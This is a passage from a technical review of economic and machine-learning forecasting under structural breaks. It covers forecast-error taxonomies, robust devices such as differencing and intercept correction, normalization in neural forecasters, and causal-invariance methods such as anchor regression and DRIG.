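where n is the number of observations and n₁ is how many of them come from before the break. The middle term is the squared bias from old data, and the last is the cost of estimating the slope from a limited sample. Ten post-break observations alone give an MSFE of 1.125. Adding ten older ones lowers it to 1.08 if the slope changed by 0.3, but raises it to 1.33 if the slope changed by 1. For autoregressions, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that the best choice also depends on whether the break makes the series more or less persistent.

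The figure of 0.64 for K is rough, because the derivation replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, and for random walks the actual pre-break share of the squares varies a lot from one history to another. Hendry also requires E and R to stay positive, but random walks that start at zero often turn negative. If both start well above zero, the pre-break share is closer to 0.8, and the products of E and R no longer average to zero.

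The losing model may not deserve to be called causal. After the break, the exchange rate no longer affects output, and the model loses because it averages two regimes. Clements and Hendry (2010) point out in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that a break is as much a feature of the model as of the process. If the forecaster added a variable that switches from 0 to 1 at T₁ and let the coefficients depend on it, her expanded equation would have constant coefficients and no break. The example therefore counts against causal models that omit or misdate breaks, which may be most causal models in practice.

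### Where forecast errors come from

Hendry's more general argument divides the forecast error into eight parts and asks which of them average zero. He derives this taxonomy for systems of many variables, but one variable is enough to show how it works:

yₜ = m + ρ(yₜ₋₁ − m) + εₜ

Before the break, the long-run mean is m and the slope is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. After the break, they are m′ and ρ′. Even with unlimited pre-break data, a misspecified model would give estimates mₚ and ρₚ that differ from m and ρ. Its estimates from the available data are m̂ and ρ̂. For a forecast one step ahead from the latest value y, the parts are as follows.

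| Source of error | Contribution | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The slope changes | (ρ′ − ρ)(y − m) | Zero |
| The long-run mean changes | (1 − ρ′)(m′ − m) | Not zero |
| The model has the wrong slope | (ρ − ρₚ)(y − m) | Zero |
| The model has the wrong long-run mean | (1 − ρₚ)(m − mₚ) | Not zero |
| Sampling error in the slope | −(ρ̂ − ρₚ)(y − mₚ) | About zero |
| Sampling error in the mean | −(1 − ρₚ)(m̂ − mₚ) | About zero |
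| Error in measuring the latest value | −ρ̂ × (measured y − true y) | Zero if the data are right on average |
| New noise | ε | Zero |

A changed or misjudged slope causes a forecast error proportional to y's deviation from its mean. This error can be large if the economy is far from its mean when the break comes, but it fades at longer horizons and has no consistent sign, because y is above its mean about as often as below it. A changed mean adds the same error, (1 − ρ′ʰ)(m′ − m), to every forecast h steps ahead. This error grows towards the full size of the shift as h increases.

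A change in slope can also move the mean. With an intercept, the equation is yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and the long-run mean of y is c/(1 − ρ). If c stays at 1 while ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the mean rises from 2 to 5. Hendry counts such a change in slope as a shift in the mean.

Hendry expects the model's estimated long-run mean to be right on average, because nearly all estimation methods make the in-sample errors average zero. That expectation holds only if the sample contains no earlier break that the model missed. Suppose a series averages 120 for 80 periods and then 100 for 20. The fitted mean is 116 and the errors average zero over the whole sample, but the last 20 errors average −16. The full-sample regression in the exchange-rate example has the same problem.

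Sampling error causes little bias, which is easiest to see when the mean is zero. Reversing the sign of every shock in a history would reverse the sign of the series and of the forecast error, but leave the estimated slope unchanged. If the noise is symmetric, the two histories are equally likely, so their errors cancel on average. Sampling error still adds variance, and it can add a lot if the inputs to a regression stop moving together. Hendry gives a case with 100 observations in which the variance of one combination of the inputs rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The forecast error variance roughly doubles, although no coefficient has changed.

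Errors in the latest data also usually add variance, but if the first published figures are consistently too high or too low, they affect the forecast much as a location shift does. A later list by Hendry and Clements adds changes in the variance of the shocks and again ranks shifts in means as the most damaging source of forecast error.

Castle and colleagues make the stronger claim that if the outcome's mean stays fixed, forecasts remain unbiased even when every coefficient and the mean of every input change. This holds only if the forecaster measures the inputs from their new means. If an input with a coefficient of 2 rises by 1 on average and she still subtracts its old mean, her forecast rises by 2 on average while the average outcome doesn't change.

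### Pulling forecasts back to the old mean

The same autoregression can be written as an equation for the change in y:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = −(1 − ρ)(yₜ₋₁ − m) + εₜ

The model forecasts a fall when y is above m and a rise when y is below m, which econometricians call equilibrium correction. This makes forecasts more accurate while m stays the same, but keeps them wrong after m has moved.

Suppose unemployment has a long-run mean of 5% and ρ is 0.8, and the mean then jumps to 9%. The table shows average outcomes and one-step forecasts when unemployment starts at 5%.

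| Periods after the shift | Average outcome | Model's forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.44 | 5.64 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 6.95 | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| 4 | 7.36 | 6.56 | 6.95 |
| Long after | 9.00 | 8.20 | 9.00 |

The model's forecasts are too low by 0.8 in every period. From the second period on, it forecasts a fall in unemployment while unemployment keeps rising. The no-change forecast is also too low by 0.8 in the first period, but its error then shrinks by a fifth each period.

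If the noise has variance 1, the model's MSFE long after the shift is 1.64, compared with 1.11 for the no-change forecast. Without a shift, the model's MSFE would be 1 and the no-change forecast's would still be 1.11. So for a series this persistent, the no-change forecast is only slightly less accurate than the model when there is no shift. If ρ were zero, the no-change forecast's MSFE would be 2.

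Most standard forecasting models correct towards an equilibrium. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists as examples vector autoregressions (which forecast several variables from their joint past), dynamic factor models, DSGE models and most models of changing variance. Many also contain long-run relations between variables, such as a stable ratio of consumption to income. Clements and Hendry show that if the mean of such a relation shifts, forecasts of growth have the same bias every period until someone changes the model. The bias can be large, because the relation may have a large mean while growth rates are small.

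Castle and colleagues tested this on British data by fitting models to output growth up to the end of 2007 and then forecasting annual growth for the 14 quarters to mid-2011. An autoregression's forecasts were too high by 1.13 percentage points on average, and the no-change forecasts by only 0.11. But their MSFEs were close, at 2.71 and 2.60, because the no-change forecasts' higher error variance (2.59 against 1.44) nearly offset their smaller bias. A model that added inflation and interest rates did worse than both, with an MSFE of 4.1 over 13 of those quarters.

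For unemployment in the same recession, a model based on a long-run economic relation forecast better than the no-change rule. Over about 150 years, British unemployment had moved with the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth. Output fell by 6% in 2008–2009, and a model based on growth alone predicted a large rise in unemployment, but it rose only from 5.5% to 8%. The relation that included interest rates held up because they had fallen too. The best model that used it had an MSFE of 0.62 for 2009 to 2014, against 0.99 for the no-change rule. This comparison covers only six annual forecasts, however, and in 1944–1949, when the mean of unemployment shifted, the no-change rule was among the most accurate methods.

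Which model forecasts better also depends on the horizon. Hendry and Clements report a comparison in which simple extrapolations were more accurate than the econometric model of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, up to four quarters ahead. Twelve quarters ahead, the bank's model was more accurate because the larger variance of the simple methods' errors outweighed their smaller bias. In *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, Clements similarly derives that non-causal models do better at short horizons if the evaluation period includes spells after breaks.

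### Why the latest outcome is useful

Last period's output came from the new relation, βR plus noise, so it reflects the new cause, the new coefficient and anything else that now affects output, including factors the forecaster doesn't know about. Clements and Hendry give this as the main reason simple rules succeed. The forecaster doesn't have to identify the causes or estimate their effects, because last period's output already includes their combined effect.

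The last outcome also contains that period's noise, so σ² counts twice in the no-change forecast's MSFE. It also reflects the causes as they were one period earlier. If the latest interest rate implies an output of 90 and the one before it implied 100, the no-change forecast is still about 100, while a forecaster who knew the new relation would forecast 90. Differencing uses the latest outcome and intercept correction uses the latest error, and both can be combined with a causal model.

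A good deal of this advantage comes from forgetting old data, which a causal model could do too. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a controlled test with 300 artificial monthly series, each in two versions that were identical until one shifted in level. A rule that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier was unaffected unless the shift fell within the last year. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older shifts but strongly affected by recent ones. Exponential smoothing, which used the whole history but can give more weight to recent values, coped best with a shift six months back. These methods all forecast a series from its own past, so their results differ because of how they use history, not because of causal information. Hendry's example can't separate the effect of using causes from the effect of using old data, because the regression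 uses both and the no-change rule uses neither.

Knowing the causes can still help after a shock, even if nobody foresaw it. Hendry (2005) discusses the 1970s oil crisis in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*. Inflation models with and without oil prices would both have failed at first, because neither could forecast the jump in oil prices. Afterwards, only the models that included oil prices would have fitted again.

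The argument for the latest outcome does not extend to every non-causal predictor either. Leading indicators are series that tend to move before the economy does, and forecasters often combine them into an index. Hendry expects them to forecast badly after breaks if they neither cause output nor result from it, because they are then unlikely to shift when output shifts. Adding such an index to a model of changes can make the model less robust, because the index can bring back a dependence on a long-run mean that differencing had removed.

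## Forecasts that correct themselves from recent errors

After a location shift, a model that corrects towards the old mean keeps making errors of the same sign. A forecaster can use one such error to adjust the next forecast, without knowing what moved the mean. Forecasting rules that do this automatically are called robust devices. Castle and colleagues compare them to insurance, because they reduce errors after a shift but make forecasts less precise the rest of the time.

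### Four devices

Each device is a short procedure that the forecaster repeats every period:

1. Differencing: take the latest value and forecast no change. If the series is trending, take the latest change and forecast that it will repeat.
2. Intercept correction: subtract the model's latest forecast from the outcome, and add the difference to its next forecast.
3. Differenced equilibrium-correction model: estimate the model as usual and keep its coefficients, but replace its fixed growth rate with the latest growth rate, and its fixed long-run mean with last period's value of the long-run relation.
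4. Short estimation window: discard all but the most recent observations, re-estimate the model on those, and forecast from it.

In the autoregression for unemployment, the original model forecasts a change of −(1 − ρ)(yₜ − m), where m is the old mean. The differenced version is

forecast of yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ρ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

and m has dropped out. Intercept correction gives exactly the same forecast one step ahead, because the model's latest error contains the same mistake about m as its next forecast.

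In that example ρ was 0.8 and the mean jumped from 5% to 9%, so unemployment averaged 5.80, 6.44 and 6.95 in the first three periods. The differenced model forecasts 5.80 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 6.44 for the second period and 6.44 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 6.95 for the third, so it has no bias from the second period on. The original model's forecasts stay 0.8 too low on average. But the differenced model's forecast also includes the latest shock, so with noise of variance 1 its MSFE is 2, which is worse than the original model's 1 + 0.8² = 1.64.

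### What a correction costs

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a constant mean plus independent noise with variance σ². If the mean shifts by d, forecasting with the old mean gives an MSFE of σ² + d². The last value is an unbiased forecast once it comes from the new regime, but its error is the difference between two draws of noise, so its MSFE is 2σ². The last value is therefore better if |d| is larger than σ. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, find much the same threshold for intercept correction and differencing, each of which doubles the error variance.

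With σ = 1 and d = 3, the old mean has an expected squared error of 10, and the last value has one of 2. In the first period after the shift, however, the last value still comes from the old regime. Its error then contains the whole shift and two draws of noise, so its expected squared error is 9 + 2 = 11. Averaging several recent values reduces the noise but slows the recovery, because the average includes values from the old regime for longer.

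| Period | Old mean | Last value | Average of last 2 | Average of last 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1st after | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.25 |
| 2nd after | 10 | 2 | 3.75 | 6.31 |
| 3rd after | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.50 |
| 4th after | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.81 |
| 5th and later | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Using the last value as the forecast also adds error in periods without a shift. If 90 such periods come before this shift, a forecaster who always uses the last value needs 13 periods under the new mean before her total expected squared error falls below that of someone who always uses the old mean.

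She can also add only a fraction c of the latest error to the old mean. The MSFE is then (1 + c²)σ² + (1 − c)²d², which is lowest when c = d²/(σ² + d²). If d equals σ, the best fraction is a half, and the MSFE is 1.5σ² instead of the 2σ² from a full correction or none. However, she can't calculate the best fraction because she doesn't know d.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tested partial corrections on averages of several economic forecasts. Adding about 0.3 of the previous error worked best, but the improvement was usually small. It was larger from 2022 to mid-2025, when corrected forecasts were 12% better even with a fraction estimated from earlier data. For real output, the benefit shrank at longer horizons. In the formula above, 0.3 is the best fraction when the lasting part of the error is about two-thirds the size of the noise, so these forecasts probably did not have large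 uncorrected shifts most of the time.

Averaging is less attractive when the break is still under way. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry work through an example in which the mean rises by 1 in total, quickly at first and then more slowly, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. After one observation from the break, either correction gives an MSFE of 0.042 for the next period, against 0.118 with no adjustment. One period later, the forecaster can average her last two errors. This lowers the error variance from 0.020 to 0.015, but raises the bias from 0.12 to 0.20 because the average lags further behind the rising mean. Overall, averaging raises the MSFE from 0.035 to 0.053.

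A robust device does worst after a one-off outlier, such as a misrecorded figure. If the jump of 3 lasts only one period, the old mean's MSFE returns to 1 in the next period, but the last value's MSFE is 11 again because it carries the outlier forward. After only one unusual observation, the forecaster can't tell whether it is an outlier or the start of a lasting shift.

Short estimation windows can also reduce bias, but they increase noise. Re-estimating a model can help even if the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed, because sampling error matters much more once the inputs stop moving together. In a 50-observation example from Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, sampling error then adds ten times the noise variance to the mean squared forecast error. By their formula, re-estimating with one new observation cuts this to about 0.9 times the noise variance. The improvement comes from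 adding the new observation, not from discarding old ones, and short windows did badly in their simulations when the inputs became more correlated.

### Tests on economic data

Hendry and Mizon tested a robust device on Japanese exports, which collapsed in the financial crisis. They fitted an autoregression for the annual change in the logarithm of exports to monthly data from January 2000 to June 2008, and forecast one month ahead for the next three years. The robust version was

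forecast of yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.95(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The annual change in log exports fell to about −0.7, which means exports fell by about half, although Hendry and Mizon describe this as a fall of more than 70%. The autoregression's forecasts were too high while exports were falling and too low while they recovered. Its root MSFE was 0.124, against 0.098 for the robust version, so the robust version's MSFE was 38% lower.

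The robust version overshot at turning points because it extrapolates the latest change. If the annual change goes from −0.2 to −0.4, the next forecast is −0.59, which is far too low if the decline stops there. Hendry and Mizon consider the extra error in quiet periods a small drawback given the protection against sudden shifts. The standard errors they report, 0.039 for the autoregression and 0.076 for the robust version, suggest that it isn't so small. The test also covers only one series, over a period chosen because it contained a collapse.

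The British forecasts from the same recession show when corrections help. For output growth, adding the autoregression's latest error to its next forecast lowered its MSFE from 2.71 to 0.96, and differencing the model that included inflation and interest rates lowered that model's MSFE from 4.1 to 1.3. Both corrected models beat the no-change rule, which had an MSFE of 2.60, so the estimated models did contain useful information. For unemployment, where there was no comparable shift, intercept correction raised the best model's MSFE from 0.62 to 1.27. This is close to the doubling that the theory predicts, but six annual forecasts are too few to make the match strong evidence.

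A change in British banking law in 1984 can be used to test whether a forecaster who knows the cause of a break still needs a robust device. Banks began to pay interest on current accounts, so people moved savings into them and M1, a narrow measure of the money supply, grew rapidly. An established model of M1 did not include the new interest rate. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) reports that this model forecast falls in real M1 during the fastest rise on record, while the same model in differences produced forecasts with no visible bias.

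Castle, Fawcett and Hendry compared intercept correction with a causal repair for the same episode. They added the new interest rate to the model, with a weight that rose as people learned about the accounts. The estimates of this weight were unusable for the first three quarters. Once they settled, the repair cut the root MSFE by 55% relative to the old model. Intercept correction was more accurate at first, but the repaired model was more accurate after three periods. However, the economists chose the shape of the learning curve with hindsight.

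A model can also become robust by accident. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a simple autoregression to monthly British output for 2019 and 2020, which included the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The model fitted those two years very badly but forecast the next 18 months well. A second version, with added terms for the lockdown shifts, fitted much better but forecast much worse. The unmodelled shifts had pushed the first model's coefficient on last month's output towards one, which made its forecasts close to no-change forecasts. The second model included the lockdowns only as changes of level and did not allow for changes in how strongly output depended on its own past.

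An intercept correction can use errors from an earlier, similar episode instead of the latest error. For the 2021 inflation surge, *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses a model's errors from February 1978 to January 1979, when energy prices were also pushing inflation up. Unlike a correction based on recent errors, this one can start before the model has failed. But the forecaster has to pick the right episode, and the paper acknowledges that using a single reference window is somewhat arbitrary.

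Forecasting competitions provide broader evidence because they compare many methods on many series. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing have done well in them, including the M3 competition that Makridakis and Hibon reported in 2000, and many forecasters concluded that simplicity itself improves forecasts. Hendry and Mizon object that these methods were also robust to location shifts, and that the competitions included no complicated but robust models, so robustness could explain the results instead of simplicity. The British growth forecasts support this objection, since the differenced model with several variables beat the simpler no-change rule.

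Rankings in forecasting competitions also depend on how often the forecasters restart from newer data. In the comparison with Norges Bank's model, a rule that differences the data twice ranked last when it forecast 12 quarters in a single run. It ranked first when the evaluators split the same period into three runs, because more of its forecasts then started after a shift.

### Subtracting the level in neural forecasters

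Some neural forecasters remove the recent level from their inputs in a way that closely resembles differencing. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, introduced a model called NLinear. It subtracts the last value from every value in the input window, applies a weighted sum, and adds the last value back. Leaving out any constant, its forecast one step ahead is

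forecast of yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + w₁(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ) + w₂(yₜ₋₂ − yₜ) + …

If every value in the window rises by 4, the forecast also rises by 4, so it retains no old mean. Setting w₁ = −0.8 and the other weights to zero gives the differenced model from the unemployment example. Zeng and colleagues present the subtraction as a simple normalization for data with distribution shift. The link to econometric differencing follows from the algebra and is not taken from their paper.

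In practice, however, econometricians estimate the model first and difference it afterwards, whereas NLinear learns its weights with the subtraction already in place. If the training data consist of a constant mean and independent noise, the best weights average the whole window. With 96 input steps, the length used in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), the MSFE in periods without shifts would be about 1% above the minimum. But the forecasts would take 96 steps to recover fully from a shift. A model trained on data with few shifts can therefore learn to respond to them slowly, even though its design allows a fast response.

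Zeng and colleagues compared NLinear with several Transformers, neural networks that learn which parts of a sequence to relate to each other. On daily exchange rates 96 days ahead, the mean squared error was 0.081 for repeating the last value, 0.089 for NLinear and 0.148 for the best Transformer. On hourly electricity use, which has strong daily cycles, the error was 1.588 for repeating the last value and 0.141 for NLinear.

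These results are only weak evidence that the subtraction itself helps, because a plain linear model without it also beat the Transformers on these data. Compared with that model, NLinear was clearly better on weekly influenza data (an error of 1.68 against 1.95 at 24 weeks), about equal on traffic and electricity, and slightly worse on exchange rates.

Reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, removes the scale of the window as well as its level. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift*, proposed it as a layer that can go around almost any forecasting network:

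1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the input window.
2. Subtract the mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. Multiply its output by the standard deviation and add the mean back.

The original version of RevIN also rescales the data with two learned parameters. By the same algebra as before, RevIN is closer to the averages in the table above than to the last value. After a shift, the window's mean mixes old and new levels until the old values have left the window, and the network has to learn to correct for the gap between that mean and the new level.

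According to *NoRIN* (2026), nearly all modern forecasting networks now use RevIN. The paper also describes work that replaces the mean with the median so that outliers don't distort the normalization. This makes it even harder to tell outliers from shifts, because the median of a window changes little after a shift until about half the values come from the new level.

In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) tested the method by training the same Transformer with different normalizations. They evaluated it on dates and users absent from the training data. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts 24 steps ahead from a window of 168.

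| Data | Training-set mean and standard deviation | RevIN |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 |
| Traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 |

The two learned parameters made almost no difference. The new electricity users may consume much more or less than the old ones, and RevIN adjusts for that difference as readily as for a change over time, so its enormous gain on the electricity data doesn't measure how well it handles structural breaks. The traffic data varied little between users or periods, so there was less to correct, and RevIN made the forecasts worse.

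Berthelier and colleagues also question the claim that RevIN solves distribution shift. RevIN can adjust for a new level or scale, but not for a change in what follows a given window, which is a form of concept shift. If a series tends to return to a stable mean, its current level shows whether a rise or a fall is more likely, but a network given only the normalized window loses that information. *Non-stationary Transformers* describes a related loss, "over-stationarization", in which different series look so alike after normalization that the network cannot easily treat them differently.

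One response is to remove only part of the level. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) does this by adding a parameter α to RevIN. Setting α to 1 gives full normalization, 0 gives none, and values in between leave some of the original level and scale in the input. This resembles an intercept correction that adds only a fraction of the latest error, though the paper describes α as balancing stability against preserving information.

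### Pretrained models after breaks

Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, are large networks trained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training. They can still respond to a shift if it appears in the recent data they receive as input. Some also normalize that input. Chronos-2, for example, standardizes each window internally, much like RevIN (*Severe but Harmless*, 2026).

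It is hard to tell from public data how well this works after a break, because the models may have been trained on the test series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of those datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. This leakage is especially a problem when testing breaks, because a model trained on data from the years after a crisis has in effect been given the new mean. The paper therefore compares a pretrained model, TimesFM-3, with classical methods on newly generated artificial series.

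*TS-Fault* (2026) deliberately damaged the structure of test series and compared 21 forecasters. Three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, were among the most accurate on the undamaged data. Under the faults, their errors grew by average factors of 555, 512 and 366, the three largest increases in the comparison. Such ratios look worse for a model whose initial error is small, but these models also had the largest absolute errors. The paper suggests, without testing this, that they rely on patterns learned in pretraining, such as regular cycles and series that move together, and can't adapt when a fault changes those patterns. Removing the window's level would not help with most such faults, because a changed cycle is not a location shift.

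A real break had a milder effect. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared pretrained and econometric forecasts of price volatility for 50 assets before and after 1 March 2020, when the pandemic reached American markets. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Most pretrained models that were less accurate than Log-HAR, a simple regression on recent averages of volatility, in one period were less accurate in both. More elaborate versions of that regression changed rank the most, and after the break they were among the least accurate models at daily and weekly horizons.

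However, the later period runs well beyond the first weeks of the pandemic, so its averages are little help in judging how quickly each model recovered. Average error can be much lower than the error during a change. In a study of traffic speeds cited in *Severe but Harmless*, the overall error was about 3 miles per hour, but the error during transitions between traffic regimes was near 11.

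## Why causal predictors are expected to stay accurate

Robust devices can correct forecasts only after a break has shown up in the outcome. A causal predictor should need no such correction, because the rule that links the causes to the outcome should stay the same while the rest of the system changes. Economists call this property autonomy, and Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in the 1940s.

### The argument and its premises

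The argument needs three premises:

1. The mechanism of the outcome stays the same, including the distribution of its noise.
2. The inputs include every direct cause of the outcome, and the noise is independent of them.
3. The new environment differs from the old ones only by interventions on variables other than the outcome.

Such an intervention can change how common each combination of causes is, but the outcome still comes from the same equation and the same noise, so its distribution given its causes stays the same. A campaign against smoking reduces the number of smokers, but someone who still smokes runs the same risk of lung cancer.

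It follows that, if the mechanism is linear with noise variance σ², no predictor has a lower worst-case MSFE than the causal one. The causal predictor has an MSFE of σ² in every environment that the premises allow. Any other predictor has an MSFE of at least σ² in an environment where an intervention has replaced all the non-causal inputs with random numbers, because those inputs then add no information about the outcome beyond what the causes provide. The error can be far larger if a predictor gives a cause the wrong weight. If the weight is off by δ, an intervention that moves the cause by t adds a squared bias of δ²t², and t has no upper limit.

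Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version of this theorem for any set of inputs given which the outcome has the same distribution in every environment, whether or not those inputs cause the outcome. An effect of the outcome can belong to such a set if its own mechanism also stays the same. Robustness also depends on which changes are possible. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that a predictor built on all the stable information is not always the most robust, although earlier minimax results suggested it would be.

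Forecasters can test for invariance across the training environments, but they have to assume it holds in the new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that anyone can prove a useful guarantee about an unseen environment without a similar assumption.

A missing direct cause does no harm if it is independent of the inputs and its distribution stays the same, because it is then part of the noise. If its distribution changes, the outcome's mechanism appears to have changed. A missing cause that also affects the inputs is worse. If smokers at one hospital are more likely to have worked with asbestos than smokers elsewhere, smoking predicts a higher cancer risk there, even though neither smoking nor asbestos is any more dangerous.

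The guarantee also assumes that the mechanism is known. In practice it is estimated, and a strong intervention can push the causes outside the range of the training data. The true mechanism may still hold there, but the fitted model's predictions are not supported by data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a linear relation.

### Finding causes by testing for invariance

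The argument can also run backwards. If the causes give an invariant relation, a search for invariant relations may reveal the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure. Their faster version works as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the inputs and fit one regression of the outcome on it, using the data from all environments.
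2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. If they differ, reject the subset.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Keep only the inputs that appear in every accepted subset.

The analyst must know which environment each observation came from, but not which variables changed. If each test has a 5% error rate, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability. When it passes, the final intersection contains only true causes. The risk of naming a false cause is therefore at most 5%, however few environments there are.

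To see what the procedure can find in the lung-cancer example, suppose that smoking causes cancer, cancer causes weight loss, and the analyst has enough data from two hospitals to detect every difference between them.

| What differs between the hospitals | Accepted subsets | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None |
| Patients' diets | Empty; smoking | None |
| Smoking rates | Smoking; smoking and weight loss | Smoking |
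| Both | Smoking | Smoking |

With only one environment, the empty subset of inputs always counts as invariant, so the procedure identifies no causes. In a linear model with normal noise, a separate intervention on each input is enough to identify all the causes, and for some graphs a single well-placed intervention is enough. A forecaster of national output who has two or three past regimes to compare may well be unable to identify any causes this way.

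Peters and colleagues compared their procedure with six alternatives in 100 simulated settings. It kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while each alternative reached 40% or more in some settings. Keeping this rate low makes the procedure less able to detect true causes. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-normal noise, was best in 54.

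Hidden common causes weaken the procedure because even the true set of causes can then fail the test. Often no subset passes and the result is empty. Peters and colleagues also describe a weaker test that allows for hidden variables, but its brute-force version searches over possible coefficients, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The intersection of the accepted subsets makes a poor predictor. If all the environments are identical, it contains no inputs, so the forecast is the average outcome. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out data. When only smoking rates differ, that subset would usually be smoking and weight loss. Including weight loss improves predictions until a hospital widens its screening, as in the earlier example, and weight loss becomes rarer among its cancer patients, a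 change that did not occur in the training data.

They also show that invariance can improve average accuracy as well as worst-case accuracy. In their linear example, one input is an effect of the outcome, and the strength of this effect varies randomly between environments. If it varies around zero, a model that omits this input is at least as accurate on average as a pooled regression on all inputs. If it varies around another value, the pooled regression can be more accurate on average until the variation becomes large.

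### Limited shifts and anchor regression

Arbitrarily strong interventions are rare, and protection against them makes predictions worse when the shift is mild. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate this with a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the outcome:

X = A + H + ε₁

Y = X + 2H + ε₂

In training, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. H and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Ordinary least squares gives 5/3, because X also contains information about H. If a new environment fixes A at t, a predictor with coefficient b has an MSFE of

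(b − 1)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1

For the causal coefficient, this is 5 for every t. For least squares, it is 3.67 when t is 1 or −1, as in training, and it exceeds 5 only when the shift is more than twice that size.

Anchor regression is a compromise between these two solutions. The anchor is a variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the hospital, the time period, or A in this example. With all variables centred on zero and r = Y − bX as the residual, the method chooses b to minimise

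E[(r − E[r|A])²] + γ E[(E[r|A])²]

The second term measures how far the average residual differs between hospitals or periods, and γ sets how heavily to penalise these differences.

- At γ = 0, the method ignores the differences and fits only the relation within each group. In the example, b is 2.
- At γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the average residual has to be zero in every group. This is the instrumental-variables estimate, which economists use to measure causal effects, and in the example it gives b = 1.

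The last of these is causal only if the anchor meets the usual conditions for an instrument. It must affect the outcome only through the inputs, be independent of the hidden variables, and move the inputs in enough different ways to separate their effects.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for linear systems the objective equals the worst-case MSFE over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused in training, up to √γ times as strong. With γ = 5, b is 9/7, which gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts in A of up to about 2.24. This coefficient has a lower error than the causal one until the shift reaches about 3.5.

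To choose γ, the forecaster has to guess how large the next shift will be compared with past ones. She faced the same difficulty when choosing what fraction of her last error to add to the next forecast.

The worst-case result still holds if the anchor affects the hidden variables or the outcome directly, although the coefficients are then no longer causal. Even a very strong shift may then not favour the causal coefficient. For example, if A is 0 and H shifts by t, the MSFE is 5 + 4t² for the causal coefficient and about 3.2 + 1.8t² for least squares. Least squares has the lower error for every t because X rises with H and so carries some information about the shift that the causal coefficient does not use.

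### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages, but environments can also differ in how much their variables fluctuate. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use both kinds of difference in a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimises

lowest error + γ × (average error − lowest error)

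where the errors are the MSFEs of the same predictor in the different training environments. At γ = 0, the method is least squares on the environment with the lowest error, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, it approaches coefficients at which a small change would affect the lowest error and the average error equally, which is the "invariant gradient" of the name. This limit is causal if the training interventions reached all the inputs and spared both the outcome and the hidden variables.

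DRIG's basic theory also requires a reference environment with smaller disturbances than the others. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is equivalent to anchor regression. If their variances also differ, DRIG protects against shifts in more directions. With just two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can do so in all directions if the interventions affected every variable.

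Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on data from human cells in which biologists had used CRISPR to perturb one gene at a time. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, and the test environments came from perturbations of genes outside these ten. The largest error across 50 test environments fell as γ rose to about 5, then levelled off. DRIG generally did better than anchor regression. However, these 50 environments were the ones, out of hundreds, where least squares fitted to the unperturbed cells had done worst, so the test favoured methods designed for large shifts.

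They also predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients, training on 784 patients from four American regions and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG was more accurate than pooled least squares, but anchor regression was not. The data did not satisfy the assumption about a calm reference environment, so the basic theory did not guarantee DRIG's success. However, the test sample was small.

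### Causal regularization with two environments

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop both the reference environment and the assumption that the data come from a linear system. Their predictor is still linear, and it uses only the average squares and products of the variables in two environments. If R₁(b) and R₂(b) are its MSFEs in the two, then

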